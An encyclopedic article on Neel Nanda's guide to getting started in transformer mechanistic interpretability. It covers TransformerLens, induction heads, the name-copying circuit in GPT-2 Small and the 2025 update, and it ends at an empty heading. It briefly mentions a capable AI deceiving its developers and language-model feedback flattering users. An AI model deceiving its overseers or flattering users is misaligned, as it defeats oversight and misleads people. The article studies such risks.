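# Neel Nanda's "Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability"

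## The guide, its author and the terms it uses

"Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability" is a guide for newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a trained neural network's internals to find out how it computes its outputs. Neel Nanda, then an independent researcher, posted it on 25 December 2022 and later revised it. In it he set out what a beginner should learn and which tools to use, gave a test for when each step is complete, and described several ways to start a first research project. He published an updated guide in September 2025.

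### Recovering the source code

In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda defines mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering neural networks "from the learned weights down to human-interpretable algorithms", and compares this to turning a compiled program back into source code. Programmers write source code in a language people can read, with named variables and functions. A compiler translates it into a binary, which consists of machine instructions and lacks most of those names. Someone who has only the binary can still find out what the program does by patiently watching it run, guessing what one routine does and testing the guess.

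Nobody writes a neural network's source code. Training starts from random numbers and adjusts them a little at a time, in whatever direction improves the network's answers, until the network is good at its task. On AXRP (2023), Daniel Filan's podcast on AI risk research, Nanda called the definition of the field "annoyingly fuzzy" but set himself a demanding version of it. He wanted to find the actual algorithms, including the intermediate steps, that lead from input to output. Plenty of other interpretability work has a less demanding goal. A saliency map, for instance, highlights the parts of an image that most affected a classifier's output but doesn't show how the classifier used them.

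The comparison with a binary assumes that a network contains something like the readable source code a binary was compiled from, which may not be true. Nanda (2024), in the conference talk *Mechanistic Interpretability*, described this as the field's core hypothesis: models learn algorithms that people can comprehend, but are not rewarded for making them legible. Individual successes support the hypothesis but don't settle how far it extends.

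Nanda had a practical reason for making the bet. A capable AI system might behave well because it has the aims its developers intended, or because it has learned to deceive them, and he told AXRP that it could be hard to know which. He also said that the work was fun, and that this mattered quite a lot.

### Inside a transformer

Transformers are the networks behind modern language models, and the 2022 guide is almost entirely about them. A GPT-style model takes in text and predicts what comes next. It processes the text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example Nanda gave on AXRP, "nappies" splits into two tokens.

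Nanda's glossary includes the sentence "John and Mary went to the shops, then John gave a bottle of ...", which a decent model continues with "Mary". The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019 on which beginners often practise, the list has 768 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. If the vector at one position is x when it enters a layer, the layer's attention heads compute an addition, a, which makes the vector x + a. The layer's MLP then computes a second addition, m, from x + a, and x + a + m goes on to the next layer. This description leaves out some rescaling.

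This running total at each token position is called the residual stream. Every component reads its input from the total and adds its output back, so a component in layer 9 can use what a component in layer 2 added. Because the total is a sum, researchers can also separate it to see what each component contributed. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. In this example, "Mary" should score highest.

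Attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones. At each position, a head divides its attention among the tokens so far and brings over a mix of their information in the same proportions. Different parameters determine where the head attends and what information it moves, so researchers can study the two more or less separately. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time and consists of many simple units called neurons. MLPs hold about two thirds of a language model's parameters, and in 2022 researchers understood little about how they worked.

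Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they stay the same whatever text goes in. Activations are the numbers the model computes while processing a particular text. A researcher can run the network as far as some activation, replace it, then let the run continue. If setting one neuron to zero makes "Mary" no longer more likely than "John", that neuron mattered to the answer.

Nanda's glossary defines two more terms, and he warns that both are fuzzy. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as "this text is Python code". A circuit is the part of the model that computes later features from earlier ones. Less formally, it is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable task.

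The standard small example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. If "Harry Potter" occurs early in a passage, a head in an early layer records at the position of "Potter" that the preceding token was "Harry". When "Harry" appears again, a head in a later layer, called the induction head, uses that record to attend to "Potter" and raise its score. The circuit that produces "Mary" in GPT-2 Small is much larger. Kevin Wang, Arthur Conmy, Alexandre Variengien and colleagues traced it in 2022 through more than two dozen heads, which together detect that "John" appears twice, reduce later heads' attention to that name and copy the other one.

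### Neel Nanda

Nanda writes in *About Me* that he finished a pure mathematics degree at Cambridge in 2020 and interned at the trading firms Jane Street and Jump Trading. He then spent a year interning at the Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind and the Centre for Human-Compatible AI to find out what AI safety research was like. He next worked on language models at the AI company Anthropic under Chris Olah, who had led the earlier work on circuits in image models. Much of the vocabulary above comes from two of the group's papers that Nanda contributed to, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*.

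Nanda had left Anthropic by the end of 2022. In February 2023, Filan introduced him to AXRP's listeners as an independent researcher who was producing resources to help build the field and about to join DeepMind. Nanda later told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with an interview podcast, that he joined DeepMind expecting to be an individual researcher. The team's lead stepped down a few months later and Nanda took over, "by accident" as he put it. He still leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team.

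Nanda had been in the field for perhaps a year and a half when he wrote the guide, but the field was tiny. He told 80,000 Hours that in a small, fast-growing area a person can become one of the most experienced very quickly, for reasons that have little to do with talent.

Nanda has since become more pessimistic about the field's main aim, ambitious mechanistic interpretability, and MATS's *Neel Nanda* page dates this change to the middle of 2024. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues reported that the DeepMind team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering towards problems with a more direct bearing on safety. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar shift at Anthropic, away from a long-term agenda of fully understanding networks' mechanisms. The source-code comparison therefore fits the work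 Nanda was inviting people to do in 2022 better than it fits the two teams' current priorities.

### Four months of teaching material

The guide was one of several pieces that Nanda released between October 2022 and January 2023, and it is easiest to understand alongside them. According to the dates on his blog, he released a video walkthrough of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* on 14 October and an annotated list of his favourite papers on 18 October. The list was for people who did not know which parts of the research papers deserved their effort. Nanda marked what to study closely, what to skim and what to ignore, including in his own work. For example, he told readers of the induction heads paper to skip nearly all of its rigour.

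Six days later he posted a guide to prerequisites with Jess Smith. Nanda and Smith thought people "wildly overestimate" the skills they need to start, so they wrote a short list. It covers linear algebra, basic probability and calculus, Python, the machine learning library PyTorch, and a thorough grasp of transformers. A later note at the top points readers to the 2022 guide as a better place to begin.

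The glossary followed on 21 December. Nanda wanted one place to look up definitions that were scattered across papers not written as introductions. He also meant it to give an overview of the field to someone reading it from the start. The guide came out on Christmas Day and added an order for using the other pieces, which they had lacked. Three days later he began *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a sequence of posts proposing research questions that a newcomer could take up. Its contents page lists the guide first, ahead of the sequence's own introduction. Readers were supposed to go straight from learning the basics to choosing a problem.

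On 31 January 2023 Nanda published *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide*, which he called a compressed version of the original guide. He wrote it for a weekend hackathon run by the AI safety organisation Apart Research. He suggested that readers watch an hour-long video on transformers, skim a demonstration of TransformerLens (his software library for examining models), copy the demonstration into an online notebook, pick a problem and start. He conceded that a weekend was too short to learn the prerequisites properly, so he suggested looking things up whenever they got stuck.

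### Who the guide is for, and what they should end up with

Nanda wrote the 2022 guide for people who are fairly new to mechanistic interpretability but already know they want to learn it. Anyone still wondering what the subject is gets a link to an explainer instead. The goal is what he calls "a decent level of baseline knowledge", and he gives it five parts:

- a grounding in the key concepts of machine learning and of mechanistic interpretability;
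- an intuition for how a transformer works mechanically, meaning what the parts are and how they fit together;
- enough familiarity with the tools to load a model and run quick, rough experiments;
- a rough map of the literature, covering what researchers know and the main kinds of open problem;
- a sense of the basic techniques, of what convincing evidence about a model's internals looks like, and of how to begin poking at one.

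This standard is modest in some respects. For example, Nanda asks only that readers know roughly what literature exists and where to find it. But nobody learns to run quick experiments or judge evidence by reading about it, so he says near the start that learners should spend at least a third of their time writing code and playing with the insides of models.

Nanda justifies the rule by how quickly experiments can be run. In ordinary machine learning, an experiment may mean training a model and waiting hours or days for results. Mechanistic interpretability mostly works on models that somebody else has already trained, so once a learner has the basics, a simple experiment on a small model should take minutes. A wrong idea then wastes little time, and the learner can try many ideas. He also concludes that no sharp line separates reading a paper from doing research, since someone reading properly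 will have the paper's model open and will be checking the paper's basic claims.

The fraction is a judgment, which Nanda introduces as a "core belief" without comparing people who learned in different ways. The argument from speed is stronger, but it depends on small models being informative about large ones. When AXRP's Filan asked how well such findings scale, Nanda said that he was confused about this, that it was an empirical question, and that there was not much data. His main evidence was the induction head. He and his colleagues at Anthropic had found it in models with two layers and no MLPs, and then in every transformer they examined, up to about 13 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. This uncertainty hardly matters for learning the craft, since a beginner picks up the same habits on a small model either way, but it matters more for how useful the beginner's results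 are.

### The links to his own work, and the revisions

Nanda opens the guide by telling readers that most of its links go to things he made himself, and that he feels "somewhat bad about this". He explains that the field was young and small, and that few other people were producing teaching material for it. His appendix of other resources fits that explanation. It includes Jay Alammar's illustrated introduction to transformers and Andrej Karpathy's minimal GPT code, which are both good but teach the architecture in general rather than how to interpret it. Even so, a newcomer who followed the guide closely would have learned the subject largely through Nanda's explanations, software and choice of problems.

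The guide became somewhat less dependent on Nanda's own work when he revised it. The fundamentals section is now, in his words, "in large part an annotated guide" to tutorials by Callum McDougall, which come with exercises and solutions. A good part of those tutorials still teaches Nanda's TransformerLens.

Nanda left no dated record of his changes to the guide, so readers have to infer them from the text. His advice on model size mentions LLaMA 7B, which Meta released in February 2023, two months after the guide first appeared. He also links to a walkthrough of reverse-engineering modular addition that his blog dates to 12 March 2023, so at least some of the present text is from then or later.

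The fundamentals section of the original guide probably relied on Nanda's own videos on transformers. In the hackathon quickstart, which condensed the guide as it stood in January 2023, he sent people to those videos and did not mention McDougall's tutorials. In the revised guide, McDougall's tutorial is the main resource for that step and the videos are an optional extra. The exercise at the end seems to have been kept, since in both the quickstart and the current guide the learner fills in a template notebook to build a working GPT-2, with tests to check the code.

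## Learning the fundamentals in four steps

Nanda divides the fundamentals into four steps. Each has a success criterion that readers can use to judge whether they have finished, and anyone who already meets it can skip the step.

| Step | Success criterion | Nanda's rough estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning prerequisites | Write and train an MLP in PyTorch that solves MNIST | 10–40 hours |
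| Transformers | Write GPT-2 in a template notebook that comes with tests | 10–20 hours |
| Tooling | Work through a tutorial and understand 80% of the solutions | 10–20 hours |
| Key concepts (optional) | Read the whole glossary and follow the gist of most of it | 5–20 hours |

The guide doesn't include time estimates for the steps. When a reader asked for them in the comments, Nanda replied with guesses that add up to between 35 and 100 hours. He was "extremely uncertain" about them because so much depends on what people already know and how deep they choose to go. He didn't want them in the post itself because estimates mislead easily. He wrote that people who expect to finish something in under 20 hours may feel bad when it takes 60 to do right.

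### Machine learning and transformers

MNIST is a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The learner writes a network that takes an image's 784 pixel values and returns ten scores, one for each digit, then trains it until the right digit usually scores highest. Writing this short program teaches the basic pattern of machine learning: layers of weights, a loss that measures how wrong the answers are, and a loop that adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Nanda refers readers who are missing any background to the prerequisites guide he wrote with Smith.

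Nanda deliberately chose an easy exercise. Machine learning has many niches, and a newcomer to interpretability can do without most of them. He wanted readers to have enough context to learn more, and he repeated his and Smith's warning against over-preparing. He advised readers to move on when in doubt and come back if they noticed a gap.

He is stricter about how learners manipulate tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of axes. He tells them to use einops and einsum, two tools that let them label the axes, and says that people who don't will introduce a lot of subtle bugs. For example, an attention pattern is a square table with a row for each token and a column for each token it might attend to. If a programmer mixes up the rows and columns, the table is still the right size, so the code runs without an error but gives a wrong answer.

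Nanda wants readers to have a "gears-level model" of transformers, meaning that they know what every parameter and activation is and how the parts fit together. They get it by writing GPT-2 themselves, without copying and pasting. In his hackathon quickstart, Nanda estimated that the notebook alone would take 2 to 8 hours. The tests matter because a transformer with a mistake often still runs. One learner, who described the exercise in the blog post *Transformer Lens*, had little PyTorch experience and had to stop to get used to einsum's notation. The learner found most of their mistakes by running the tests and printing each layer's output.

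Rebuilding a model that anyone can download is worth the long time it takes, because the later work consists largely of reading and changing activations. Someone who has written the code knows which line produces each activation and what shape it has.

As an extra, Nanda suggests reading the first half of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which rewrites a transformer's calculations in an equivalent form that is easier to analyse. He tells readers to stop before the part on two-layer models.

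### Tooling and TransformerLens

For the tooling step, readers work through McDougall's tutorial on TransformerLens and induction heads and compare their answers with the solutions. Nanda recommends using Colab, Google's online notebook service, to avoid losing days to setting up a computer. He also suggests learning a plotting library. He describes his own research as a cycle of running an experiment, plotting the data, staring at it, getting confused, and forming more hypotheses.

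Nanda wrote TransformerLens after he left Anthropic and tried to do research independently. In the library's README, he recalls being "extremely frustrated" by the open-source tools. There was excellent software for using and training models, but very little for examining their internals. He modelled the library's main features on Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool.

A user mostly needs three operations. The first loads a model by name. The second, `run_with_cache`, runs the model on some text and returns both its scores for the next token and a cache of the activations it computed. Each activation has a name. For example, `blocks.5.attn.hook_pattern` holds the attention patterns of all the heads in layer 5, counting from zero.

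The remaining operation, `run_with_hooks`, lets the user intervene in a run. A hook is a function that the user attaches to one of those named points. When the run reaches that point, the library passes the activation to the hook, which can record it or return a different value for the rest of the model to use.

The library has changed a lot since 2022, and Nanda no longer maintains it. Jonah Larson, a software engineer, took over as primary maintainer in February 2026 when Bryce Meyer needed to step back. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) announced the project's biggest release so far on 17 April. Depscope's package index entry, *transformer-lens*, lists a later version, 3.1.0, and about 19,000 downloads a week.

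Earlier versions ran every model through the library's own transformer implementation, so researchers could write an experiment once and use it on any supported model. But someone had to rebuild each new architecture in that code, and any difference from the original could introduce a bug. Support for new models fell behind what researchers wanted to study. Version 3 instead uses the model code from HuggingFace, the main source of open models, and adds hooks through an adapter. Larson reported support for 48 architectures and 9,000 models at release, compared with roughly two dozen model families when version 2.0 came out.

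Someone following the 2022 guide today will find that many tutorials still use the old loader, `HookedTransformer`. The beginner's tutorial *how to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines*, for instance, uses it to load GPT-2 Small. Such code runs on version 3 of TransformerLens, but according to the library's *Model Tables*, the next major version will drop the old loader.

By default, the old loader rearranged a model's weights to make them easier to analyse, which changed some of its activations but not its predictions. The new loader leaves the weights as they are, so a learner's activations may differ from an old tutorial's even if the learner has made no mistake. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` restores the old behaviour.

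The main alternative to TransformerLens is now NNsight, which *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) introduced as a way to express interventions on any PyTorch model. Its companion service, NDIF, lets researchers run experiments remotely on models too large for their own hardware. *nnterp* (2025) describes a library built on NNsight that keeps the exact HuggingFace models and gives them all one interface. TransformerLens 3, which came out five months later, had much the same aim. For sparse autoencoders, which the 2022 steps don't cover, *Interpreto* (2025) lists several separate libraries, including SAELens.

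A beginner still has good reason to start with TransformerLens, since McDougall's exercises use it and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field's methods, calls it a key practical tool. NNsight makes more sense for someone who already knows they want to study a very large model.

### Finding induction heads in GPT-2 Small

The tutorial teaches the library through induction heads. A version of the exercise, which fits in a few lines of code, is to find which of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads (12 layers of 12) are induction heads.

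A sequence of T random tokens is written out twice, so with T = 4 the model's input is A B C D A B C D, at positions 0 to 7. At the second B, position 5, an induction head should attend to the token that came after the first B, which is C at position 2. The distance back is 5 − 2 = 3, or T − 1. This distance is the same for every token in the second copy, so at position i in that copy, an induction head attends to position i − (T − 1).

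The cache contains the attention from every position to every earlier one. Writing A(i, j) for the attention that a head at position i pays to position j, the head's induction score is its average attention to the predicted position across the second copy:

score = (1/T) × the sum of A(i, i − (T − 1)) for i from T to 2T − 1

The score runs from 0 to 1, since each head divides a total attention of 1 among the tokens so far. In TransformerLens 3, the whole experiment looks like this:

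```python
import torch
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2", device="cpu")
T = 50
half = torch.randint(0, model.cfg.d_vocab, (1, T))
tokens = torch.cat([half, half], dim=1)
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(tokens)

i = torch.arange(T, 2 * T)  # positions in the second copy
for layer in range(12):
    pattern = cache[f"blocks.{layer}.attn.hook_pattern"]
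    print(layer, pattern[:, :, i, i - (T - 1)].mean(dim=-1))  # a score per head
```

With T = 50, a head that spread its attention evenly over all the tokens so far would score about 0.014. A perfect induction head would score 1, so a strong one should be easy to spot in the printout.

Random tokens matter here because the model can predict some ordinary text from its training alone. It may continue "Harry" with "Potter" because the name was common in its training data, whether or not "Potter" occurred earlier in the passage. This particular string of random tokens wasn't in GPT-2's training data, so the model can't have memorized it. Each token in the first copy is drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 50,000, so the model can't predict it. If the model does much better on the second copy, it must be using the first.

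The exact distance also matters because GPT-2 Small has heads that attend to an earlier occurrence of the same token. These heads help it detect that "John" appears twice in the sentence about the bottle of milk. On the second B, such a head attends to position 1, one place before the induction target, so it gets a low induction score.

A head that always attends 49 tokens back, whatever the tokens are, would be a false positive when T is 50, with a perfect score. The problem is worse when T is 2, because the target is the previous token and plenty of heads might attend to that. Repeating the test with several values of T deals with this, since only a true induction head would change how far back it attends to match T.

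The learner can also predict part of the result before running anything. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads develop only in models with at least two attention layers, because an induction head relies on another head in an earlier layer. So no head in GPT-2 Small's first layer should score highly on this test for long repeats.

A high score shows where a head attends, but not whether the model depends on that head. To test this, the learner can use a hook to set the head's output to zero, then rerun the model and see whether it gets worse at predicting the second copy. The effect may be small if other induction heads do the same job.

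The score is also weak evidence of what a head does with ordinary text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool for examining heads across a wide range of text and used it on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Luger, Kamath and colleagues describe induction in which the earlier token needs to match only loosely, so the head might respond to a related word or a translation. They also warn that a head's behaviour across all text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. They cite an earlier case in which researchers found a head that predicted the next item in an ordered series, then saw it copying, comparing and producing acronyms on more general text. A high score on repeated random tokens therefore isn't enough to conclude that induction is what the head is for.

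### The optional survey and the case for low standards

Nanda's final step is a quick tour of the field's concepts using his glossary. He wants readers to be able to look down the table of contents and, for 80% of the sections, have a rough idea of what the section is about, why they might care and what they would come back to it for. In the glossary, he advises people to move on when they get confused and to skim his long tangents when they get bored.

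These steps demand less than a university course because Nanda thinks people get good with the tools by using them on problems they care about. He therefore expects them to learn more from working on a problem than from spending the same weeks on extra preparation. The modest requirements also help anxious or perfectionist readers feel that they can stop preparing.

However, readers can check some of the criteria more reliably than others. They can see whether their program recognises handwritten digits, and the GPT-2 notebook has tests. But they have to judge for themselves whether they "understand 80% of the solutions", and following a solution is much easier than producing one. Someone could honestly pass the tooling step and still not know how to start writing code in an empty notebook. In the research half of the guide, Nanda suggests dealing with this by editing existing code.

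### The first stage of the 2025 guide

By September 2025 Nanda had replaced the steps with a single opening stage that has a time limit. He advises learners to pick up the bare minimum as fast as they can and start doing research after at most a month, meaning a full working month of about 200 hours. That is double the top of his 2022 estimates, but it is a maximum and covers more material. Learners now move on when the time is up, even if they don't feel ready, whereas in 2022 a perfectionist could always decide that they hadn't quite met the criterion for moving on.

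The largest addition is a set of techniques. Nanda lists four as essential:

- activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run of a model into another to measure its effect on the output;
- linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations;
- sparse autoencoders, small networks that split activations into many rarely active components that people may be able to interpret;
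- maximally activating dataset examples, the pieces of text that most strongly activate some part of a model, which a researcher reads to guess what that part responds to.

Learners should understand each technique well enough to code it on a simple model like GPT-2 Small. They can look things up and get help from a language model, as long as they can correctly explain the core of the method. For sparse autoencoders, they only need to use one that someone else has trained.

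He also sets an exercise in steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. The learner has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs them all through a small model, and averages the residual stream at a middle layer for each group. Subtracting the sad average from the happy one gives a vector, v. As the small model generates text, the learner adds a multiple of v to the residual stream x, giving x + cv. Another language model then rates how happy the text seems, and the ratings go up if v works.

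The first token of a prompt tends to have unusual activations that can spoil the result, so Nanda says to leave it out of the averages. The result also depends heavily on the multiple c, so learners should try a range of values.

In 2022 GPT-2 was the natural model to practise on. Nanda still uses it for simple exercises, but in September 2025 he recommended Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, as a good default. Qwen3 comes in many sizes and can run with or without written-out reasoning. He preferred its dense models, which use every parameter to process each token, because models that use only a fraction of their parameters at a time tend to be larger and need more hardware.

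Nanda's 2025 guide treats language models as a main teaching tool, whereas the 2022 guide mentions ChatGPT only for help with a plotting library. Nanda now says that these models struggle to beat experts but often beat novices, and that learners who don't use them regularly are probably missing out. He advises giving the model the relevant paper or source code instead of relying on what it learned in training.

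Nanda suggests that learners write an explanation of each of the four techniques, give it to a language model along with a survey of the field, and revise it until the model finds nothing wrong. Because feedback from these models tends to be too favourable to the user, he recommends presenting the explanation as somebody else's and asking for help criticising it. This would partly make up for the weakness of self-assessment in the 2022 criteria, although a learner can't always tell when the model's corrections are wrong. He expected this part of his advice to become outdated quickly.

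The original step of writing a transformer from scratch is almost unchanged. The recommended exercise now comes from ARENA, a London training programme that puts its materials online for free, and Nanda's own videos are still available for anyone unsure where to begin. The tooling step also remains, with more techniques to practise and a wider choice of models. Nanda now assumes readers know the machine learning prerequisites, and tells them to fill any gaps with a language model's help. Instead of touring the glossary, learners read a few papers, using a language model to summarise them and answer questions.

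## Choosing and carrying out a first research project

In the second half of the 2022 guide, Nanda describes three ways to continue after learning the fundamentals: building on a paper, working on a concrete problem, or reading around the field. He suggests reading about all three, since much of the advice for one applies to the others, and pursuing whichever appeals.

If none appeals, Nanda suggests starting with a paper. Readers load the model it studied and try to reproduce its claims as they read, focusing on those that look suspicious. They then summarize the paper's ideas, techniques and limitations, and follow up whatever remains unexplained. If they can't think of an extension, he suggests checking whether the results hold in a different model. A paper is a sensible default because its known results help beginners notice when their own code is wrong.

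Starting from a problem is harder, and Nanda recommends trying it first only to people who find it exciting. Reading around the field suits someone who wants to know what researchers have found before committing to a question, but he warns that it is easy to read passively. He would rather people understood a few papers deeply and made something from the ones they liked, such as a talk or a notebook that reproduces the main claims. He advises anyone who feels stuck after several weeks on one route to try another for a few days.

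Nanda himself built on someone else's paper in March 2023. Kenneth Li and colleagues had trained a small GPT-style model, Othello-GPT, on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. They found that its activations contained the state of the board, but that simple linear probes read it poorly. In a follow-up dated 28 March, Nanda showed that linear probes worked well if they were trained to classify each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white.

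### The problem list

The problem list, *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, gives each problem a difficulty rating:

- **A:** a good problem for beginners, which might take a few days to two weeks after some preparation;
- **B:** approachable for beginners, but likely to take at least several weeks;
- **C:** harder or vaguer, and possibly enough for an internship of two or three months;
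- **D:** ambitious, with only a rough idea to start from.

Nanda described the ratings as rough guesses and told newcomers to choose a problem rated A or B. He wrote that a beginner's sense of what should be easy is "wildly, wildly miscalibrated", so beginners should start with a problem that seems almost too easy.

GPT-2 Small has backup heads, which take over when a researcher deletes an important head. In one problem on the list, Nanda asks whether other kinds of head, such as induction heads, have backups too. A beginner could start with the repeated-token test, delete the strongest induction heads, and look for later heads that then do more to predict the next token.

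People who can't choose a problem can pick their five favourites, try each for a day or two, and continue with the one they like best. Nanda wanted this to feel like a hackathon, with quick, untidy experiments, because people often spend weeks building elaborate infrastructure or perfecting a proposal before they have learned anything from a model. He also told beginners to aim to learn and have fun, since important original research is very hard as a first project without a mentor.

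### What a beginner can run

Nanda thought newcomers were too drawn to the largest models. He recommended models ranging from a one-layer transformer to about 2 billion parameters. A free Colab notebook was enough for models up to the size of GPT-2 Medium (roughly 350 million parameters). He considered models of 6 or 7 billion parameters, such as GPT-J or LLaMA 7B, the largest worth attempting, and warned that even these would be a pain. He was stricter about training, and advised particular caution with fine-tuning anything larger than GPT-2 Medium.

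Memory is much of what limits the size of model a project can use. At 16 bits, each parameter takes two bytes, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs 14 GB for its parameters alone. Cached activations take additional memory.

In 2026 a model of this size is a routine choice for anyone who can rent a GPU. A card with 24 GB of memory can hold a 9-billion-parameter model, which takes about 18 GB. In his 2025 guide, Nanda recommended TransformerLens for models up to 9 billion parameters. He still suggested Colab for a quick start, but expected people to outgrow it and learn to rent a machine. NNsight's remote service has offered access to a much larger model, the 405-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3. Small models are still worth using because experiments on them are faster.

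### How GPT-2 Small picks a name

*Interpretability in the Wild* is a good paper to reproduce. In it, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When the paper came out, Nanda called this perhaps the third well-understood circuit in a real model (*A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022).

A token's score is called its logit. To measure how strongly the model prefers the right name, a researcher subtracts one logit from the other:

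logit difference = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

A positive value means the model gives Mary a higher probability than John. A difference of 3.5 makes Mary about 33 times as likely as John, because the ratio of the two probabilities is e raised to the logit difference. Subtracting also removes any effect that raises both logits equally, such as that of a component that only detects that a name should come next.

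Activation patching needs a second prompt. Here the learner can change the second "John" to "Mary", giving "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now John, so the logit difference should be negative. The learner runs the original, or clean, prompt and saves its activations. They then run the changed, or corrupted, prompt, but overwrite one activation with its saved value. The patching score measures how much of the original answer comes back:

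score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean prompt, −3.5 on the corrupted one, and 1.75 after patching. The score is (1.75 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 5.25 / 7 = 0.75, so patching this one activation closed three quarters of the gap. A score of 0 would mean the patch had no effect, and 1 would mean it fully restored the clean logit difference.

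The learner can work out some scores in advance. The two prompts differ only in one name, which is a single token, so patching the residual stream at that token before the first layer must give a score of 1. After the last layer, only the final position affects the prediction, so patching at the final position must give 1 and patching at the changed name must give 0. Attention heads in the layers between carry the information from the name to the final position, and a plot of the scores by layer and position will show roughly where this happens.

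Wang and colleagues used a more precise variant, path patching, which changes a head's effect on chosen later components and leaves its other effects alone. They started at the output and worked backwards:

- *Name mover heads*, in layers 9 and 10, attend from the end of the sentence to "Mary" and copy it to the output.
- *S-inhibition heads*, in layers 7 and 8, turn the name movers' attention away from "John", the subject.
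- *Duplicate token heads*, in earlier layers, detect that "John" has already appeared and pass on where. Some induction heads do the same job, which nobody had seen them do before.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. One group makes the correct name less likely, which Wang and colleagues speculated might protect the model from being confidently wrong. Across 100,000 sentences with varied names, places and objects, the average logit difference was 3.56, and the model gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. When they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average value, the logit difference was still 87% of the original.

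### An elaborate story and a misleading technique

Nanda thought the most common mistake among junior researchers was inventing an elaborate explanation when a simple one would do. For example, GPT-2 Small could answer "Mary" by always copying the first name, without keeping track of who has the drink and who is about to receive it. Swapping the names in the opening clause would test this, and Nanda recommended trying many such small edits to see which ones break the behaviour.

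Always copying the first name fails this test, but the rule that Wang and colleagues proposed is still simple: find the names, drop any that repeat, and output what is left. If both names repeat, no name is left, so the model should make more mistakes. They tested this by adding a sentence in the middle that mentioned Mary again, for example to say that she had a good day. The model then preferred John 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length wasn't the cause. Mentioning Mary again shouldn't affect a model that follows who is giving what to whom. But the model still got the right name 77% of the time when the rule gave no answer, so the rule can't be the whole explanation.

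Nanda also warned people about trusting a powerful technique without asking how it could mislead them. For example, deleting a component and measuring the damage can understate how much the component matters, because others may compensate. When Wang and colleagues deleted all the name mover heads, which write the answer, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. The team added the eight most influential of these to the circuit as backup name movers. They suspected that the model had learned this behavior from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but they didn't test the idea.

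The 87% figure can mislead in a similar way. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that lower the correct answer's logit, came even closer to the whole model's logit difference. But it no longer matched the model when the researchers deleted whole groups of heads from both and compared them again. The full circuit passed that test but failed a harder one, in which the researchers searched for deletions that would make the circuit and the model differ. They found differences of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference.

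Deleting the first layer's MLP hurt performance on the task, whereas deleting any other single MLP did little harm. The first MLP may simply be important on every input, so this result doesn't show that it does something special with names. In his 2025 guide, Nanda uses this MLP as an example of how novices miss dull explanations.

Two papers from 2026 give a learner more reasons to be careful. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports that GPT-2 Small gets 79.7% of these prompts right, far below the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues found. The two numbers may not conflict, because Wang and colleagues counted only how often the right name scored higher than the other name, and a test that required it to beat every token in the vocabulary would be harder. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* includes a description of the circuit by GPT-5, which named the main groups of heads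 but credited the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research. It also said that the S-inhibition heads lower John's score directly, when they work by redirecting the name movers' attention. A learner who asks a language model for help with this exercise may therefore get a partly wrong answer recalled from the model's training data instead of an analysis.

### What Nanda stopped recommending

On 19 July 2024 Nanda added a note to the problem list saying it was "fairly out of date" and no longer a reliable source of problems worth working on. He said it lacked, for example, sparse autoencoders, which he then considered one of the more interesting areas in the field.

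Fourteen months later, in the 2025 guide, he wrote that the field was at the tail end of a fad for incremental work on sparse autoencoders. He meant papers, including some of his own, that slightly improved the method or applied it to a new task just to see what happened. His team had spent much of 2024 on the technique. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a December 2025 talk, he said that sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but that linear probes and steering vectors did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

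Nanda also listed two older fads, interpreting toy models trained on algorithmic tasks, as he had done with modular addition, and finding circuits of heads and layers, as Wang and colleagues had done. He still thought activation patching was worth learning, but researchers who found a circuit often had no obvious next step. A head can do several unrelated jobs, so knowing that it belongs to a circuit may not explain much. He thought that by 2025 a new circuit was no longer enough for a paper unless it revealed something deeper about the model.

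The "Mary" sentence can still serve as practice. Nanda put his warning about fads after his advice on first projects because people doing a first project shouldn't worry about novelty.

### Mini-projects and sprints

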